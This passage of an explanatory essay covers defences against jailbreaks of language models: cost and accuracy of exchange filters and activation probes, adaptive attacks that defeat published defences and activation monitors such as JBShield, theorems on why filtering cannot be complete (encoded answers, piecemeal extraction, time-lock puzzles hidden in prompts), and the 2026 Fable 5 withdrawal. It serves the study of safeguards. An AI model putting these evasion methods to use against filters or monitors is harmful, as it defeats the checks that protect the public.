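Their solution is an exchange filter, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This alone raised the cost of filtering by half, so they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive filter. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic passed on, the average cost is

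*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

The first version of this cascade used a small language model that needed about a third as much compute as the main filter and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the main filter on everything. The second version replaced the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed. The probe needs almost no extra compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first version's.

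The table compares the systems. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the prohibited questions.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange filter | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
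| Probe, then exchange filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The older filters added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, while the newest system adds less than 1%.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally robust, the last would still have shown at most one serious jailbreak about 15% of the time. The universal jailbreaks are better evidence. Participants found four that got every question answered against the older filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and none against the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. However, experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small model.

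Cunningham and colleagues also overstate the fall in refusals. They compare the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own measurement for the older design is 0.073%. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

A filter can also fail because it is less capable than the model it protects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of an attacker who talks with the model in a language or encoding that the filter can't understand. Improving the model without improving the filter could make the whole system easier to attack.

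### Monitoring activations

Probes are attractive because they need little computation beyond what the protected model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the same saving in computation as the reason for using probes against misuse.

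A probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, which gives a score *z*, and a higher score means that harm is more likely. Training one to work while the answer is still appearing raises a problem, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph, and then one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% for the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens at a time and weight each position *t* in the training by

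*w*ₜ = *e*^(*z*ₜ) ÷ Σ *e*^(*z*ₛ),

where *z* is now the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions *s* in the exchange. Positions where the probe sees no harm get almost no weight, so the harmless start of a harmful conversation does little to distort it. The averaging keeps one odd token from setting off an alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate filters did. Combining the probe with the Haiku filter worked better than either alone, partly because the two made different mistakes.

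Longer tasks need more than this because the evidence of an attack may be spread over a long record. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) studies this problem in AI agents that carry out many steps for a user. Its monitor carries information forward from earlier steps, and its training labels apply to sections of the record instead of the whole.

A monitor that reads activations can still be fooled. JBShield, a detector for open models, measures one signal of harmful content and another of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its creators had reported a success rate of 0% for some attacks on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack using knowledge of how the detector worked. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the best one. An attacker has to suppress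 only one signal, and this attack kept the harm signal below its threshold while the jailbreak signal stayed strong.

Derya and Sunar then built a detector that compares a prompt's activity along the refusal direction across several layers and token positions, and flags unusual patterns. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They think it is harder to fool because a jailbreak has to weaken the refusal signal while keeping the activations looking normal. That is plausible, but they designed both the detector and the attack on it, and another team might find a better attack. Their attacks also needed the model's weights, which users of closed commercial models don't have.

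### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Like a judge that scores jailbreaks, a filter produces mostly false alarms if real cases are rare enough. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- false alarms: 0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000
- share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ 100,950 ≈ 0.9%.

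The filter wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, yet only about one in 106 flagged conversations (0.9%) is harmful. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise that share to only about 1.9%. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than one in 105,000 harmless conversations.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Interrupting 100,000 answers out of 100 million is a modest nuisance, but closing 100,000 accounts would punish many innocent people. Companies can therefore set a low threshold for triggering a second check and a high one for imposing serious penalties. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 900 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, two filters trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so the probe is valuable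 because it makes different ones.

Monitoring accounts over time also helps. If false alarms are independent, a harmless customer with 20 conversations has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of setting off this filter twice, while someone who makes 20 harmful requests would almost certainly do so. But the filter's errors on a single account are not independent either. A chemist who asks about toxic compounds every day may set it off repeatedly, and a universal jailbreak that gets past it once will probably do so every time.

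### Why a fixed test misleads

Developers often test a defence on a collection of known jailbreak prompts, which measures the average success rate over a fixed set *S*:

(1/|*S*|) Σ ASR(τ), summed over every jailbreak τ in *S*.

An attacker who can choose and revise prompts cares about the highest success rate any available prompt achieves, max ASR(τ), and the prompt that achieves it may not be in *S*. The average can be almost zero even when the maximum is close to 100%.

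In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate rose from 2% on the standard test to 96% for one defence that retrains the model, and from as low as 1% to more than 95% for two that rearrange or mark the prompt. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense when its activations become harmful, the attacks succeeded every time.

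Four of the 12 defenses were filters. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers but don't solve the problem, even when combined.

This is strong evidence against the usual test, but weaker evidence about today's best safeguards. Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and most of the others dealt with prompt injection. Three of the four filters were small classifiers, far less capable than the ones Anthropic uses, and the automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a company can hide. The researchers also put no practical limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

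They do identify one kind of retraining with a better record. In image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed, but continually generating new attacks against the model during training gave it some robustness. OpenAI applied a version of this to language models when it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red.

### Two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In the MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, the gap between plain and jailbroken requests averaged 7.6 percentage points across eight models. But it averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged about zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues kept the exact prompts secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

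DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was one of the models that gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to plain requests. Five months earlier, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) had reported FAR.AI's tests of the same model on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all of them. Using it took about 15 minutes, and two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

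The two studies used different requests and judges, so their results can't be compared directly. But the results are compatible, because the benchmark averaged over 11 techniques and a user needs only one that works. Role play and prompts that impose a special format did best in the benchmark, though most attempts failed. The benchmark's judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe, and Maple and colleagues left a twelfth technique out of the results because the judges couldn't handle it.

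Struppek and colleagues sent their prompts through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added a filter for a jailbreak that was already public. It can't add one to copies of the model that people have downloaded, so the jailbreak will keep working on those indefinitely.

Anthropic's models are much harder to break with old prompts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried six fixed techniques, including encodings and DAN-style role play, on 7,826 harmful requests. The techniques succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. When another model revised the prompt after each refusal, attacks succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed, so judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

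The newer Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5. The two types of attack that Franco used on every model succeeded 8.2% of the time on Fable 5.1, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 2.7% on Fable 5. Most of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from prompts that simply argued for the request, which worked 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. But Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the difference.

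FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while Franco recorded 620 harmful replies from it. These findings are compatible because Franco's attacks used new prompts for each request, and most requests were on topics such as fraud, misinformation and harassment, outside the weapons and cyber domains FAR.AI tested.

### Every system broken, with more effort

AISI has the longest public record of adaptive testing on commercial systems, often with the companies' cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The effort required had risen steeply in some cases. For two models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first, using a publicly known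 weakness, and more than seven hours on the second, using a new technique.

That is a roughly fortyfold increase, but it comes from one pair of models and one well-defended topic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the institute's red team, calls time a rough measure. The time needed also depends on the testers, whose methods improve as the defences do. With their older methods, the same experts might have taken even longer to jailbreak the second model, or failed.

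Protection varies just as much within a single generation of models. In Davies's examples, a universal jailbreak for one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. This helps explain why someone can post an easy jailbreak online while a company truthfully reports that its model is hard to break.

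AISI attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a public competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. More capable models did slightly better, but the difference was far smaller than fortyfold.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

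## Whether prevention can be complete, and what developers do if it cannot

AISI's experts have broken every system they tested. Either developers have not yet built good enough safeguards, or no safeguards can stop every jailbreak. Several researchers have argued for the second explanation, and some have proved theorems about it.

Complete prevention means that no prompt gets a prohibited answer. A developer could achieve this today by restricting a model to a fixed set of approved questions and answers. But as *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out, the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. The arguments that prevention cannot be complete therefore concern models that can still handle open-ended requests.

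### More wordings than a list can hold

Liu and colleagues gave the simplest argument. OpenAI had responded to jailbreak prompts with stricter rules, but people can express the same meaning in many ways, so the researchers concluded that the rules could not eliminate jailbreaks. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The defence blocks a finite list of wordings.
2. Every request has more possible wordings than a finite list can hold.
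3. So some wording of every prohibited request gets past the defence.

OpenAI seems to have added a safeguard to GPT-3.5 in late 2023, but it often failed when researchers lightly reworded a known jailbreak prompt.

The premise about lists is the weak one, because a finite rule can cover unlimited cases, as the rule for recognising even numbers does. Safety-trained models and filters also learn rules that extend beyond their examples, though imperfectly. The argument therefore shows that a list of banned phrases can't block every jailbreak, but it doesn't show that every rule a model could learn must leave a gap, or that an attacker with a few hours and one account would find it.

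### Behaviour that training has only suppressed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to show that gaps are unavoidable in the model itself. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model receives a prompt. Safety training makes α small. Behaviour gets a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the proof needs two main assumptions:

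- The average score of P₋ is at most γ, a number below zero, whatever the prompt.
- The sources remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences drawn from P₋, their predictions for the next sentence still differ by more than β on average, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A prompt then acts as evidence about which source the text comes from. Each sentence typical of P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than β on average. Those log odds start at about −log(1/α), so P₋ becomes the likelier source after roughly log(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees that some prompt of

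(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences will bring the model's expected score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

This result is worrying because the prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With values of 30 and 5, the ill-behaved source has a weight of about one in ten trillion, but a seven-sentence prompt is enough for ε = 0.1. Making that source a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences to the prompt, and generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one would add fewer than two.

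The researchers also tested the prediction on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a real ill-behaved component, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, and a system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. Safety training may even reduce the length of prompt needed to cause bad behaviour, because a larger β means a shorter prompt, and β was about five times larger with safety training than without it. Wolf and colleagues leave this effect as a conjecture.

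The main objection is that the assumptions may not hold for the behaviour that matters. The experiments tested attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, and the scores apply to single sentences. A model that has adopted a hostile tone may still refuse to give instructions for making a weapon. If training teaches the model to recover and refuse even in the middle of ill-behaved text, it may have no component that behaves badly after every prompt.

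The theorem is a good reason not to rely on safety training alone in a real system. But it covers models without filters, and its proof builds the prompt from ill-behaved text, which an input filter might easily recognise. Wolf and colleagues mention limits on prompt length as a possible guardrail. Some estimates of the length an attack needs are as low as a few sentences, however, and a limit that short would also block most ordinary uses.

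### Harm that a filter can't see

Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, to the filters. Rice proved that if some programs have a certain kind of behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into these two groups. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can always decide whether a program in a prompt or an answer would behave acceptably.

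Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. But they argue that judging what a program will do is also hard in practice, as decades of work on detecting malicious software have shown. Rice's theorem is also limited in that it rules out only a filter that makes no mistakes in either direction. A developer could still block every program that the filter can't verify as safe, which would stop all harmful programs but also a great many harmless ones.

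Their next result applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a user can teach the model any reversible code, and that a harmful answer remains harmful when encoded if the user can decode it. Suppose the bakery's customer and the assistant agree that "we open at nine" stands for the ginger biscuit recipe. An output filter that receives only that sentence can't distinguish the opening time from the recipe. Any harmless sentence could stand for a harmful one in some code, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

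The result depends on hiding the prompt from the filter. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a defence that examines inputs and outputs together, as Anthropic's newer exchange filters do. The customer also needs a code they can use without already knowing the recipe. General-purpose ciphers allow this, but they usually produce gibberish, which a filter can treat as suspicious. Models also make mistakes when they apply ciphers, but more capable models make fewer, so this limitation is becoming less important.

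A user can also avoid codes altogether and assemble a harmful whole from harmless answers. Formally, a prohibited text *w* breaks down into permitted pieces and a structure *S* that combines them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ).

If the customer asks about the flour, the spices and the oven in separate conversations, a filter that examines one conversation at a time has nothing to block. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the model can give only two different replies, and the user extracts a prohibited answer one binary digit per conversation. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations.

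This argument assumes the least about the filter but more about the attacker, who must know which pieces to request and how to combine them. Someone who already knows that may gain little from the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model's ability to output every letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know the text they want to spell. The risk is greatest when the pieces are hard to make and the plan is easy to learn, perhaps from the model itself.

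Monitoring accounts would make the 8,000-conversation attack stand out, but an attacker who needs five answers and has five accounts could easily go unnoticed. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, where access controls and user monitoring reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit that comes from the difference in computing power between a model and its filter. Developers want a filter to use much less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues ask why developers wouldn't use an equally powerful filter in place of the model, and who would make sure that the filter was safe.

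Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In one design, the solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *N*, and repeats this *t* times. *N* is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the answer quickly, but cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the steps one after another. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before.

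The theorem states that for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful answers. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The proof works by hiding a puzzle in the random choices involved in writing an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction inside, but the filter does not.

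Ball and colleagues show that such a model can exist, but acknowledge that theirs may behave in a contrived way. Nobody has shown that a commercial model would decode puzzles from someone's choice of words without instructions. An attacker could explain the procedure in the prompt, but then the filter could catch the explanation. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

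Even with the constructed model, developers can filter answers as well as prompts, and an output filter might recognise the harmful answer. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model. But it applies to answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much closer to the easy case.

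The theorems also cover only filters outside the model. A probe that reads the model's activations might detect an instruction once the model has decoded it. The theorems' limited scope doesn't prove that probes would succeed, but it fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgment about harm has to be part of the model and can't be left entirely to an external filter.

A developer can't assume that an input filter that uses little compute will recognise every request the model can understand. This practical lesson is narrower than the paper's title suggests. AISI's example of an attacker who writes in a language the filter doesn't cover is a simple case of the same weakness that requires no cryptography.

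### Raising the attacker's costs

These results show that certain perfect defences can't exist, but they don't set a minimum on the resources needed for protection or a maximum on those needed for an attack. A real attacker has to find a working prompt before running out of time, money or accounts. Many developers therefore treat prevention as making attacks require more of these resources.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible" for any developer. It expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks for its models. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. To make that possible, it keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, a policy that it says has real drawbacks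 with customers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) compares jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities. All software has flaws, but companies still release it and fix the ones they find. The comparison is imperfect because, as Anthropic notes, software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Anthropic also describes a "safety margin", which means setting the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters then reaches only those requests, and the dangerous ones stay blocked. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra false refusals would frustrate users.

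A rough calculation shows why detection matters as much as resistance. Suppose a jailbreak costs *c* to find and works for *L* days before the developer blocks it, and an attack needs *T* days of help from the model. The attacker then needs about *T*/*L* jailbreaks, at a total cost of

*c* × *T*/*L*.

If each jailbreak costs $10,000 and lasts two days, a 20-day attack costs about $100,000. Halving the time to detection raises the cost as much as doubling the price of each jailbreak.

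The calculation also shows where this strategy is weak. Fast detection does little against an attacker who needs only one dangerous answer. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, everyone else can use it for free until the developer blocks it, and developers cannot block it on models that people have downloaded. Automated attackers may also reduce *c* faster than developers can raise it. A government may easily afford a cost that would deter a petty criminal.

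Still, the impossibility theorems don't count against this view, because its holders don't promise complete prevention. The view would be weaker if the best safeguards remained easy to break however much developers invested, but AISI's limited evidence on the effort its experts needed suggests otherwise.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much a single jailbreak should matter. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it was the first model in the company's Mythos class available to the general public. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5's extra safeguards therefore kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public.

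Anthropic says that its staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release, and that none found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June the government nevertheless ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls, and the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

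Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and cited a US official who confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The public account of the jailbreak therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in playing it down.

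According to that account, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could write it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

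This is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have extracted more from Fable 5 if someone had used it on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's filters should block includes developing exploits, so the demonstration code is hard to describe as entirely routine.

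Anthropic objected on 12 June that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak was the wrong standard, and said that applying it to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". If complete prevention is impossible, every model has some narrow jailbreak, so this consequence follows almost directly. The objection doesn't settle whether this jailbreak was minor, and the government may have judged that differently on evidence it did not publish.

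The company nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

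Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. According to the same newsletter, Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would also give the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance capabilities.

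The government soon scrutinized OpenAI as well. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

The dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because the industry had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Software companies have one for ordinary vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

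- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

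The scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

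The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on when it happens. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at that time, the jailbreak would have been severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero today. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably also have scored zero or close to it.

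The moving baseline makes sense for judging a single jailbreak, because blocking information that is available everywhere achieves little. But it could also hide a gradual rise in risk. Each time a company releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, the baseline rises, and jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe even though attackers have become more capable.

Adding the scores can also understate how serious a jailbreak is. One that gives experts highly dangerous help on a single target could get a modest total, and one that scores low because it is secret could suddenly become serious if it leaked. The draft partly addresses this by letting reviewers raise the level, for instance when a single output is severe enough on its own. That leaves the hardest cases to human judgment, and the draft comes from the companies whose products it would grade.

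### Holding back new models

A developer that can't make its safeguards strong enough for a new model can choose not to release the model. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

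Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the company could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

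The release pause follows from the view that safeguards make jailbreaks harder rather than impossible. If every safeguard can be broken with enough effort, the effort it should require depends on what the attacker would gain. A filter that takes a day to defeat may be adequate for a model that adds little to existing tools, but not for one that can find vulnerabilities nobody else can. Amodei accepts that risks never fall to zero but argues that the right choices can make them very small. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but has asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match.

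Pausing releases gives Anthropic time to strengthen its filters before more capable models reach the public. It can't protect the models already in use, and it does nothing about models from other developers.
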